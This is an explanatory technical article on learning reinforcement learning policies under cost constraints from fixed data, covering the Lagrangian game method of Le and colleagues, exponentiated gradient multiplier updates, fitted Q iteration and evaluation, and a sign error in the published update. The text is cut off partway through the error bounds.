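# Lagrangian Games with Fitted Q Evaluation for Learning Policies under Constraints from Fixed Data

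## Learning a policy under cost limits from a fixed dataset

Batch policy learning under constraints uses a fixed record of past behaviour to learn a decision rule that minimises one cost while keeping others under set limits. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. For example, a company might want to use years of driving logs alone to build a controller that gets round a route quickly, rarely brakes and keeps near the middle of the lane. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, treated the task as a repeated game in which one player picks decision rules and the other sets penalties for broken limits. They estimated each rule's costs with a procedure they named fitted Q evaluation.

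In most reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the cost and adjusts. An offline (or batch) learner can't do this because it has only a fixed dataset. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that do interact with the world, and requires every policy they try during learning to keep its expected cost under the limit. An offline learner does no harm while it learns, but nobody sees how its policy behaves until someone deploys it.

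### The constrained problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, and a policy π picks an action a, or a probability for each action. The world then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The learner does not know these probabilities. Each step also has a main cost c(s, a) and m constraint costs g₁(s, a), …, g_m(s, a), one for each thing the designer wants to limit.

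A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks costs that lie further ahead: a cost t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 ten steps ahead counts about 0.35. The cumulative main cost of a policy is then

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E averages over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. G(π) is the list of the same sums for the m constraint costs, and τ is the list of their limits. A constrained Markov decision process puts the pieces together:

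minimise C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ.

Le and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets all the limits. Many later papers maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, maximises expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost at most κ. Flipping the sign of the reward gives the problem above, with κ in place of τ.

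The constrained Markov decision process is much older than its use in offline learning. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Le and colleagues point out that the classical techniques need a completely specified process and a small state space. To their knowledge, nobody before them had studied constrained policy learning in the batch setting.

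### Cumulative cost, Q-functions and occupancy

A toy case illustrates the three quantities that every method in this area uses. Suppose a van stands at a gate. It can drive straight over a railway track and reach the depot in one step, or turn onto a bridge and reach it in two. Leaving the gate costs 1 either way, the step on the bridge costs 2, and staying at the depot costs nothing. Only driving over the track incurs a constraint cost, which is 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

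The policy "always track" has C = 1 and G = 1. The policy "always bridge" has C = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and G = 0. These are the cumulative costs of whole policies.

A Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected cumulative cost of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Under "always track", the main-cost value Q(gate, bridge) is 2.8, even though that policy never turns onto the bridge, because the policy only chooses actions from the second step. Each cost has its own Q-function, and the constraint-cost value of the same pair is 0. Q-functions are recursive. Q(s, a) equals the immediate cost plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next state, with the policy choosing the action there. In this example, the immediate cost is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next Q-value, on the bridge, is 2, so Q(gate, bridge) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The recursion is useful offline because it computes a long-run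 cost from the single steps in a log.

An occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. For each state-action pair,

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

with P the probability under the policy. The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1. "Always bridge" puts 0.1 on turning at the gate, 0.09 on the bridge step and 0.81 on sitting at the depot. Multiplying each share by its main cost gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.28, and dividing by 1 − γ gives back 2.8. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives this identity for any policy and any per-step reward. So every cumulative cost, main or constraint, is a plain weighted sum of per-step costs, and the policy enters only through the weights.

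### What the dataset contains

Each row of the dataset records the state, action, next state, main cost and constraint costs for one step. One trip over the track would produce the row (gate, track, depot, 1, 1). The policy that produced the rows is called the behaviour policy, though in practice it may be several policies, such as those of a pool of human drivers. The learner often does not know the behaviour policy, and both *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allow for this in their problem statements.

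Le and colleagues state that the behaviour policy, which generated the data, may violate the constraints. This separates the task from imitation, since a van trained to copy drivers who always cross the track would also always cross it. Violations in the log are also useful because those rows record the resulting costs.

The limits can also be set after the data is collected. If the designer can compute a constraint cost from the recorded states and actions, the existing data can be used to learn a policy that follows the new limit. Le and colleagues call this counterfactual policy learning.

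### The costs of a policy that nobody has run

In ordinary classification, you can easily check a constraint by running the trained classifier over the data and counting. Le and colleagues took the outline of their method from work on fair classification, where this check is available, and they name the lack of it as a main complication of the sequential case. A new policy takes different actions from the old one and reaches different states, and it may not have produced any of the episodes (runs from start to finish) in the log. Estimating its C and G from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation.

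Suppose the log holds 100 van trips, 90 over the track and 10 over the bridge. The average main cost in the log is 1.18 and the average constraint cost is 0.9. Both averages differ from the true costs of the policy "always bridge", which has a main cost of 2.8 and a constraint cost of 0.

One remedy is importance weighting, which weights each logged episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Track trips get weight 0, bridge trips get weight 10, and the weighted average is 2.8, the correct value. This works well for a single decision but badly for many. If the behaviour policy flips a coin at each of twenty successive two-way choices, only about one episode in a million matches a given deterministic policy throughout, and its weight is about a million. This is why importance weighting is usually described, including by Le and colleagues,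 as unbiased but often high in variance. Regression-based methods typically fit a model of the environment and compute costs inside it, which gives much lower variance but can introduce bias. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. Fitted Q evaluation also uses regression, but it estimates the Q-function directly and needs no model of the environment.

None of this helps where the log has no data. If no driver ever took the bridge, any estimate of its cost is an extrapolation. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists such limited coverage among the main challenges of the offline setting, along with the shift between the old policy's distribution and the new one's. Vignola and colleagues make the more general point that, when the dynamics are unknown, nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about how the world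 behaves.

Estimation errors also have more serious consequences when a policy must satisfy constraints. If the estimate of C is too low, the policy performs worse than expected, but if the estimate of G is too low, the policy can exceed its limit without the designer being able to tell from the available estimates. A learner that searches for policies with low estimated costs will tend to find the ones whose costs have been underestimated.

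### Why fixed weights do not settle the matter

A designer who folds the constraints into a single cost, c + λg, can solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem but must first choose λ, which is difficult.

Suppose the van's limit is τ = 0.25, so it may cross the track on one trip in four. The combined cost of "always track" is 1 + λ, and that of "always bridge" is 2.8. Minimizing the combined cost therefore selects "always track" when λ is below 1.8, which gives G = 1, four times the limit, and "always bridge" when λ is above 1.8, which leaves the permitted crossings unused. The best permitted policy crosses the track with probability 0.25, for a main cost of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.8 = 2.35. No value of λ makes this policy the only minimizer. At λ = 1.8 all policies have the same combined cost, so a solver could return any of them.

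*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same argument in general, with a two-state example of its own. A problem with one objective always has a deterministic solution, whereas a constrained problem may need a random one, so even the optimal weights fail if the designer simply plugs them in and solves. (Lotteries over several policies are the way out that Le and colleagues take.)

Weights are also hard to choose. Limits come in units that people understand, such as a probability of failure or a distance from the lane centre. Weights act as exchange rates between those units, and the right rates depend on transition probabilities that the designer does not know. The designer therefore has to pick weights, train a policy, estimate its costs, and try again. With ten candidate values per weight, trying every combination takes 100 training runs for two limits and 100,000 for five.

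Le and colleagues ran such a search in a car-racing simulator with two limits, one on braking and one on distance from the centre of the track. About 10% of the policies in the grid met both limits. None of those trained with least-squares policy iteration, an older method that fits a linear function, met both. The constraint costs also tended to be sensitive to each step in the weights. The exact share deserves little weight, because it comes from one simulator and the search was a baseline for the paper's own method. A 10% success rate would be tolerable if the designer could identify the successful policies, but doing that offline requires off-policy evaluation, so the first difficulty remains. Le and colleagues instead adjust the weights using the estimated violations, raising the penalty on a limit when the current policies break it.

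### An average over episodes

The condition G(π) ≤ τ limits an average, so it does not make any particular episode safe. The van with τ = 0.25 satisfies the condition even though it drives over the track on about one trip in four.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The limit on expected episode cost is 25, and a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten exceeds the limit by a factor of four.

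Optimising under a limit on an average can produce this kind of spread even when it isn't necessary. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both from accumulating. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, so one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have eleven units or more. A policy that must stay within 5 units in every episode goes left five times and then right. It has the same expected reward, and its only disadvantage is that it has to keep count.

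The average is also measured only from the start of the episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that low early costs can therefore offset high later ones, so a robot may stay within its budget and still behave unacceptably once it reaches a narrow passage full of people. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already shown that constraints on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from whatever state it has reached. Constraints on each sample path do not have this defect.

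Discounting also makes G a slightly less accurate measure of real harm. A track crossing ten steps from now counts as 0.35 of a crossing now, so a policy can lower its G by postponing harm without avoiding it. In the experiments of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the implementations train on discounted costs, but the evaluation sums undiscounted costs over each episode.

Some formulations are stricter than a limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that requires the cumulative cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines safety state by state. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still limits the expected cost but sets the limit to zero, which rules out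 any violation when costs cannot be negative.

The version a designer needs depends on the harm. For fuel use or brake wear, the average is what matters, and an occasional trip with unusually high use or wear does not. For collisions, a limit on the average is weak but still meaningful. In their grid-world experiment, Le and colleagues assign a constraint cost of 1 to falling into a hole, which ends the episode, and they interpret their limit of 0.1 as an acceptable probability of failure. A policy that meets this limit may still fall into a hole in about one episode out of ten.

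## The constrained problem as a game between a policy and its penalties

Le and colleagues raise the penalty on a limit when the current policies break it. This sounds like a rule of thumb, but it follows from standard optimisation theory. The starting point is the Lagrangian, which adds to the main cost each constraint's excess over its limit, weighted by a penalty:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ₁(G₁(π) − τ₁) + … + λ_m(G_m(π) − τ_m),

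or L = C + λ(G − τ) for short. The usual name for the penalties is multipliers, and none of them may be negative. A policy pays λᵢ for each unit by which it exceeds limit i, and gets the same rate back for each unit by which it stays below.

Take one limit, τ = 0.1, and two policies. The fast policy F has C = 2 and G = 0.3, and the safe policy S has C = 6 and G = 0. Their Lagrangians are

L(F, λ) = 2 + 0.2λ and L(S, λ) = 6 − 0.1λ,

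which tie at λ = 13.33 (4 divided by 0.3).

Now suppose an opponent looks at the policy and then picks λ to make L as large as possible. Against F there is no largest value, because 0.2λ grows for ever. Against S the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which gives 6. The same holds for any policy and any number of limits: the worst case is infinite if the policy breaks a limit and equals C(π) if it doesn't. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem:

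min over π of max over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) = min C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ.

This does not help much in finding a policy, because the policy has to be chosen first, against a penalty that may be infinite. The opposite order is much easier to work with. If the opponent commits to λ first, the term in τ is constant and drops out, leaving the policy chooser with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single cost c + λg.

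### When the order does not matter

Moving second is an advantage, so the value when the opponent moves first (max-min) can be lower than the value when the policy moves first (min-max), but never higher. If the opponent moves first in the example, the value is 4.67, because the lower of 2 + 0.2λ and 6 − 0.1λ is highest where the two are equal. If the policy moves first, S is the only permitted choice and the value is 6. The difference of 1.33 is a duality gap.

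Lotteries over policies close the gap between the two orders of play. A lottery that draws F with probability p and S otherwise has C = 6 − 4p and G = 0.3p. At p = 1/3, G is exactly at the limit and C is 4.67, so the value when the policy moves first also drops to 4.67. Le and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of policies to include every lottery over its members. The C and G of a lottery are averages over its policies, weighted by their probabilities, so L is linear in those probabilities. It is also linear in λ, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The individual policies can be arbitrarily non-linear, because only their probabilities enter the argument.

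If we plot each policy as a point, with G on the horizontal axis and C on the vertical axis, lotteries fill in the straight lines between the points. Each λ corresponds to a line of slope −λ, raised from below until it first touches a policy. The max-min value is the greatest height at which any of these lines crosses G = τ. If F and S are the only policies, neither lies at that crossing, but a lottery between them does.

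Le and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare. S does so, since 0 is less than 0.1. If the designer mixes finitely many policies, the two orders agree as long as some mixture meets every limit. With infinitely many policies the condition matters more, because it guarantees that some finite penalty is optimal.

This can fail for a speed dial x between 0 and 1 with C = 1 − x, G = x², and a limit of zero. Only x = 0 is allowed. But at any finite penalty λ above 0.5, the setting x = 1/(2λ) has a lower Lagrangian than x = 0, so the policy chooser always exceeds the limit. A limit of zero on a cost that can't be negative, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, never satisfies Slater's condition. Le and colleagues suggest raising τ slightly in such cases. This works, but with τ = 0.0001 the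 dial needs a multiplier of 50, and large multipliers slow the algorithm down.

Slater's condition also gives a ceiling on the multiplier. Write C* for the best permitted cost and λ* for the best multiplier. Since C* is the minimum of L at λ*, it can't exceed the Lagrangian of S there:

C* ≤ 6 − 0.1λ*, so λ* ≤ (6 − C*)/0.1.

With C* = 4.67, the ceiling is 13.33, which happens to be exact. A designer who knows only that no policy costs less than 2 gets a ceiling of 40. With several limits, the sum of the multipliers is at most the safe policy's extra cost divided by its smallest margin. A safe policy that only just meets its limits therefore gives a high ceiling, which is little help in judging how large the penalties may need to be.

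### Where the game comes from

The method for finding a good λ comes from game theory. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied a learner who plays the same zero-sum game repeatedly. They wanted a method that would work when the payoff table is unknown or too large for linear programming. A table with one entry for every possible policy is both unknown and too large.

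Their learner keeps a weight on each of its n options. After every round it multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the loss that option would have incurred, where β is between 0 and 1, so options with higher losses lose more weight. It then plays the options in proportion to their weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and β is chosen to suit the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For two options and 1,000 rounds this is about 0.04. An algorithm is called no-regret if this average excess loss vanishes as T grows.

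Freund and Schapire then set this learner against an opponent who sees each move and gives the most damaging reply. The learner's average strategy and the opponent's average strategy both come within the regret bound of optimal play, even if their individual moves never converge. The argument also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), gives bounds that hold for any opponent and any finite number of rounds. Le and colleagues cite it for the two-player view.

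Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) took the step to constrained learning in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They wanted the most accurate classifier that also satisfies a fairness condition, such as approving the same share of applicants from each group. One player picks classifiers and the other picks penalties on unfairness. For fixed penalties, finding the best classifier is an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, so existing software can solve it in a single call. On four data sets, including census incomes and criminal reoffending, the resulting random mixtures of classifiers matched or beat the competing methods, up to statistical uncertainty. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to more than two classes and to several fairness conditions at once.

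The division of labour suits policies for the same reason it suits classifiers. The penalty player has one option per limit plus one spare, so it can easily keep a weight on each. The policy player has far too many options to weight one by one, but it only needs to find the best reply to a known penalty. Le and colleagues use a reinforcement learning solver to find that reply.

### One round of the game

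The general version of the algorithm, which Le and colleagues call a meta-algorithm, does not specify which solver or no-regret rule to use. Round t goes as follows.

1. The policy player takes the current multipliers λ_t and finds a best response π_t, the policy that minimises C + λ_t(G − τ).
2. The algorithm updates two averages. One is the mixture policy, a lottery with equal weight on π₁, …, π_t. The other is the mean of λ₁, …, λ_t.
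3. It computes the largest L that any multipliers could extract from the mixture, and the smallest L that any policy could reach against the average multipliers. If the two are within a tolerance ω, it returns the mixture.
4. Otherwise the penalty player sees how far π_t was above or below each limit, and a no-regret algorithm produces λ_{t+1}.

The main algorithm of Le and colleagues uses fitted Q iteration to compute the best response and fitted Q evaluation to estimate C and G.

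The proof that this stops is short. Let r_T be the penalty player's average regret after T rounds. The most that any fixed λ could have earned against the mixture is at most what the penalty player did earn, plus r_T. And since each π_t was a best response, no single policy would have had a lower average L against the same multipliers. Put together,

max over λ of L(mixture, λ) ≤ average of L(π_t, λ_t) + r_T ≤ min over π of L(π, average λ) + r_T.

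The two ends are the values from step 3, so the gap between them is at most r_T. For the standard no-regret algorithms, r_T shrinks like 1/√T, so the number of rounds needed to bring the gap down to ω grows like 1/ω². Le and colleagues prove this assuming that the solver finds the best policy and that the algorithm can compute both values exactly, but neither assumption holds offline.

The policy player gives best responses, but the penalty player has to adjust its penalties gradually, at a rate that depends on the size of the violation. If the penalty player also gave best responses, with penalties capped at 30, it would answer F with a penalty of 30, which makes S the best policy, and answer S with a penalty of 0, which makes F the best policy again. Play would alternate between F and S, and the average constraint cost would be 0.15, which is 50% above the limit.

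### The exponentiated gradient update

Many no-regret rules would do. The simplest is online gradient descent, which adds η(G − τ) to the multipliers, where η is a step size, and pulls them back if they leave the allowed region. (For a player who wants L to be large, it is really an ascent.) In their main algorithm Le and colleagues follow Agarwal and colleagues and use exponentiated gradient, a close relative of the Freund and Schapire rule that multiplies where gradient descent adds. With zᵢ = Gᵢ(π_t) − τᵢ for the excess on limit i, the update is

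new λᵢ = B · λᵢ e^{ηzᵢ} / Σⱼ λⱼ e^{ηzⱼ}.

A broken limit has a positive z, so its multiplier grows relative to the others.

B is the cap on the sum of the multipliers. Dividing by the sum makes the new values add up to exactly B, so with only one limit, λ would always equal B. In the example, λ would stay at 30, and the method would always choose S and never use any of the permitted risk. An extra slack coordinate prevents this. It is a fictitious limit with z = 0 that holds whatever part of B the real multipliers do not use, so they can add up to anything between 0 and B. At the start, each of the m + 1 coordinates holds B/(m + 1).

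Agarwal and colleagues write the same rule in a form that is easier to interpret. For each limit they keep a running total θ, which starts at zero and grows by ηz in every round. The multipliers are then

λᵢ = B e^{θᵢ} / (1 + Σⱼ e^{θⱼ}),

and the 1 in the denominator is the slack coordinate. So the multiplier is a ledger of past violations. This has a useful consequence: the average excess after T rounds is exactly θ/(ηT). If θ stays bounded, the average excess goes to zero.

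Exponentiated gradient is usually preferred because its regret grows like √(T log m), against √(mT) for gradient descent, but the constants matter when m is small. Kakade's lecture notes *Exponentiated Gradient Descent* give both bounds in full. If B is the radius of the region in each and every limit can be off by the same amount g, the bounds are 2Bg√(T ln(m + 1)) for exponentiated gradient and Bg√(mT) for gradient descent. With a hundred limits, these are 4.3 and 10 times Bg√T, so exponentiated gradient has a much smaller bound. With one limit, they are 1.7 and 1 times Bg√T. The bounds are equal at about ten limits, and the experiments of Le and colleagues have one or two. Upper bounds are a weak guide to how either rule would perform on a given problem, but these give no reason to expect the choice to matter in those experiments.

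### Two policies, round by round

For F and S, the cap is B = 30 and the step size is η = 1. The cap and the limit are the ones Le and colleagues set in their grid world, but the costs are invented. Because there is one limit, λ and the slack coordinate both start at 15.

At λ = 15 the Lagrangian of F is 5 and that of S is 4.5, so the policy player picks S. Because S is 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier's weight falls to 15 × e^{−0.1} = 13.57, while the slack stays at 15. Rescaling the two to sum to 30 gives λ = 30 × 13.57/28.57 = 14.25. The policy player keeps picking S and λ keeps falling until it drops below 13.33, where the two Lagrangians are equal.

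| Round | λ | L(F, λ) | L(S, λ) | Policy played | Excess G − τ | Share of F so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | S | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.25 | 4.85 | 4.57 | S | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.50 | 4.70 | 4.65 | S | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.77 | 4.55 | 4.72 | F | +0.2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 14.25 | 4.85 | 4.57 | S | −0.1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 13.50 | 4.70 | 4.65 | S | −0.1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 12.77 | 4.55 | 4.72 | F | +0.2 | 2/7 |

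From round 2 on, play repeats S, S, F forever. One round of F raises θ by 0.2 and two rounds of S bring it back down, so F's share of the rounds tends to one third, as in the optimal lottery. After 31 rounds the mixture has G = 0.097 and C = 4.71, compared with the ideal 0.1 and 4.67. Each round plays only F or S, so the algorithm has to return the average over rounds rather than the last policy.

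The average multiplier settles at 13.51 rather than 13.33, because a fixed step size keeps the game circling the equilibrium at a fixed distance. Larger steps increase the error. Le and colleagues used η = 50 in the grid world, and with that value λ in the example cycles through 15, 0.20 and 29.80. F is still played in a third of the rounds, but the average multiplier ends up at 15, where the best reply has a Lagrangian of 4.5 instead of 4.67. The gap in step 3 then never falls below about 0.17, even though the mixture is right.

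The open-source library Fairlearn implements the method of Agarwal and colleagues in *exponentiated_gradient.py*, with two refinements that help here. The code shrinks the step size when the gap stops improving. By default, it also solves a small linear program in each round after the first to find the best lottery over all the classifiers found so far. In the example, F and S are both available after round 4, so such a linear program would return the exact one-third lottery at once. A constrained policy learner could do the same, since it already has estimates of C and G for every policy it has played.

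The game balances estimated violations, so errors in the estimates can leave the true average cost above the limit. Suppose F's constraint cost is estimated at 0.25 when it is really 0.3. Each round of F then appears to exceed the limit by 0.15, and play settles where F gets 40% of the rounds, since 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6 × 0.1. The estimated average cost is exactly at the limit of 0.1, but the true average is 0.12.

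### What the cap does

The example ends differently if B is lowered to 10. The multiplier λ starts at 5, where the Lagrangian is 3 for F and 5.5 for S. F is chosen because its Lagrangian is lower, but it violates the constraint, so λ rises to 5.50, then 5.99, and on towards 10. λ can't exceed 10, and even there F has the lower Lagrangian, at 4 compared with 5 for S. F is therefore chosen every time, although its constraint cost is three times the limit. The same happens for every B below 13.33.

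The reason is that the cap changes the problem. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the worst multipliers for a given choice are zero if it meets all its limits, and otherwise put the whole of B on the limit it breaks most. With a cap, then, the game minimises

C(π) + B × (largest excess over any limit, or zero if there is none).

This is a soft penalty with a fixed weight. In the example, each extra percentage point of F in the mixture lowers the main cost by 0.04 and, once the mixture is over the limit, adds 0.003 × B in penalty. When B is below 13.33, the added penalty is smaller than the reduction in main cost, so breaking the limit lowers the total. The stopping test does not detect this, because F is then the solution of the capped game and the two values in step 3 converge. The designer has to check the estimated G of the returned policy, or whether the multipliers are at or near the cap.

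Le and colleagues write that solving the constrained problem exactly requires B to be infinite. But if Slater's condition holds and the game is solved exactly, any B above the sum of the best multipliers is enough, and here 13.34 would do. In practice, that sum isn't known in advance and the game is solved only approximately. For main costs between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues bound the constraint violation due to the optimiser by (1 + 2ν)/B, where ν is how much either player could still gain by deviating. By that bound, keeping this violation near 0.01 requires a B of about 100, which is also the default in Fairlearn.

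Too large a cap slows the game down. The number of rounds in Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee grows with B², so doubling the cap quadruples it. For the example with B = 30 and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives about 10,000 rounds. This is very pessimistic, since the play above reaches that tolerance in under twenty, but a larger cap does require more rounds. With B = 300, the multiplier starts at 150, and the policy player picks S 31 times in a row before it first picks F. Each of those rounds would require a full training run, and all 31 copies of S stay in the average. Le and colleagues used a cap of 30 in the grid world and 10 in the driving simulator. For a new problem, the ceiling from Slater's condition is probably the most principled guide, if the designer has a safe policy and a rough idea of its cost.

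### The minus sign in the published algorithm

The preprint by Le and colleagues defines z as the estimated G minus τ, as above, but prints the update with e^{−ηz} instead of e^{ηz}. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has the same minus sign. Implemented as printed, the update lowers the penalty on any limit the policy exceeds.

The exponent should have a plus sign because the penalty player tries to maximise L. L changes with λᵢ at the rate Gᵢ − τᵢ, so λᵢ must go up when that quantity is positive. The minus sign belongs to the textbook rule, which Kakade, like Freund and Schapire, describes for a learner who minimises a loss and therefore shrinks the options with high losses. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, whose slope is τ − G, so the two minus signs cancel. The printed exponent would be correct if z were redefined as τ − G. The convergence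 proof also supports the plus sign, since it requires the penalty player to earn nearly as much as the best fixed λ. Agarwal and colleagues print a plus sign, and the code in Fairlearn adds η times the excess to the running total.

In the example, the wrong sign makes play move away from the tie at λ = 13.33 instead of towards it. With B = 30, λ starts at 15 and the policy player picks S. S is under the limit, but the printed rule still raises the penalty, to 15.75, then 16.50, and eventually almost 30, so the policy player keeps picking S forever, at a cost of 6. With B = 20, λ starts at 10 and the policy player picks F. F breaks the limit, but the penalty falls to 9.00 and then towards zero, so the policy player keeps picking F forever. The result is therefore far too cautious or three times over the limit depending only on whether the arbitrary starting value, B/2, is above or below 13.33.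 The failure is detectable because the two values in step 3 stay about 3 apart in the first case and about 4 apart in the second, so a sensible stopping test never passes.

The gradient-descent variant in the preprint's appendix has the same sign error. It starts at λ = 0 and subtracts η(G − τ), and its projection shrinks multipliers that are too large but doesn't stop them from going negative. When the policy is F, λ goes to −0.2, −0.4 and so on, which rewards the policy for breaking its limit. Even with the sign corrected, an implementation of this variant has to clip the multipliers at zero, or a policy that stays well under its limit will drive them negative.

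The sign in the printed multiplier update is most likely a mistake in the write-up. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the driving policy breaks its braking limit in the first few rounds and then comes back under it, and in the grid world the estimated gap falls quickly towards zero. The printed rule would tend to produce the reverse in both cases. Their project page links to an implementation, and the sign of the multiplier update is the first thing to check before reusing it.

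## Fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation

Le and colleagues find each best response with fitted Q iteration (FQI), a method from 2005, and estimate its costs with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Both methods repeatedly fit a regression to the logged data.

Both FQI and FQE rely on the recursion for Q-functions. Because the Q-values are unknown at the start, both procedures begin with a guess, use it to compute a target for every row of the log, fit a new function to those targets, and repeat. With one limit, FQI works as follows.

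1. Start with any function Q₀ from a chosen class F, such as neural networks of a given shape.
2. For each row (sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′, cᵢ, gᵢ), compute the target yᵢ = cᵢ + λgᵢ + γ min over a of Q_{k−1}(sᵢ′, a).
3. Let Q_k be the function in F with the smallest average squared difference between Q_k(sᵢ, aᵢ) and yᵢ.
4. After K repetitions of steps 2 and 3, return the policy that picks the action with the lowest Q_K in each state.

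FQE starts from a finished policy π and one cost at a time. Only the target differs:

yᵢ = cᵢ + γ Q_{k−1}(sᵢ′, π(sᵢ′)).

FQE estimates C(π) by averaging Q_K(s, π(s)) over starting states. A second run with g in place of c estimates G(π). Because π supplies the next action in the target, the old driver's next action doesn't matter. FQE therefore doesn't need logged episodes that follow π from start to finish, or knowledge of the behaviour policy.

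FQE is needed in addition to FQI because FQI's Q-function estimates the combined cost c + λg, and the penalty player's update requires G by itself. FQI's Q-function also tends to be too low. When the Q-values contain errors, taking the minimum over actions tends to select an action whose cost is underestimated, and the error carries over into the next round of targets. FQE takes no minimum, so it doesn't add to this bias, although the policy it evaluates still comes from the same data.

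### Three iterations by hand

The van is at the gate again, but there is now a queue on the bridge. Each step on the bridge has a main cost of 2, and half the time the van is still there at the next step. The log has five rows of state, action, next state and cost, with only the main cost shown: (gate, bridge, on bridge, 1), (gate, track, depot, 1), (on bridge, drive, on bridge, 2), (on bridge, drive, depot, 2) and (depot, stay, depot, 0). F allows a separate value for every state-action pair, γ is 0.9, and Q₀ is zero. For the policy "always bridge", FQE gives the following values.

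| Iteration | Q(on bridge, drive) | Q(gate, bridge) | Q(gate, track) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 1 |
| Limit | 3.64 | 4.27 | 1 |

The first targets are the immediate costs. In the second iteration, the two rows from the bridge have the same state and action but different targets. One is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, because the van is still in the queue, and the other is 2. No function can match both, so least squares returns their mean, 2.9. FQE therefore averages over chance events without a model of them. The third iteration repeats the calculation with 2.9 in place of 2 as the estimate of future cost.

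After three iterations the estimate for the gate is still 16% too low. Starting from zero, K iterations add up only the costs of the first K steps. If someone stops FQE early on a constraint cost that can't be negative, it will therefore understate the cost. (The published algorithm starts from a random function, so there the error can go either way.)

FQI can also choose the wrong action if it stops too soon. With λ = 2, the penalised cost of the track is 3. The estimated cost of the bridge is below that after two iterations, at 2.8, but above it after three, at 3.61. An extra row of data, in which the van drives from the yard to the gate at a cost of 1, shows how the targets of FQI and FQE differ. In the fourth iteration, FQI assigns this row the target 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, using the lower-cost action at the gate. FQE for "always bridge" assigns it 1 + 0.9 × 3.61 = 4.25.

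When each pair has its own value, FQE converges to the cost the van would have if the frequencies in the log were the true probabilities. The review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that this kind of counting is optimal in discrete problems but can't generalise to unseen states. For inputs such as camera images, F has to be something like a neural network.

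### Regressions per round

One round of the full algorithm runs FQI on the current multipliers, then runs FQE on the resulting policy once for the main cost and once for each of the m limits. It then repeats this for the average multipliers to compute the lower value in the stopping test. That makes 2(m + 2) runs, or 2K(m + 2) regressions. With two limits and K = 50, a round takes 400 regressions. Half of them are only for the stopping test, so running the test every tenth round would cut the number of regressions by about 45%.

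### The two error bounds

Le and colleagues prove a separate bound for each procedure. Write Ĉ for the FQE estimate, π_K for the policy that FQI returns, and C_min for the lowest cost of any policy on the cost that FQI minimises. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ √γ/(1 − γ)^{3/2} × [√β_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} C̄/√(1 − γ)] for FQE, and

C(π_K) − C_min ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)³ × [√β_μ (2d′ + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} C̄] for FQI,

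provided that the number of rows n is at least of the order of

(C̄⁴/ε²) × (log(K/δ) + D log(C̄²/ε²) + log D).

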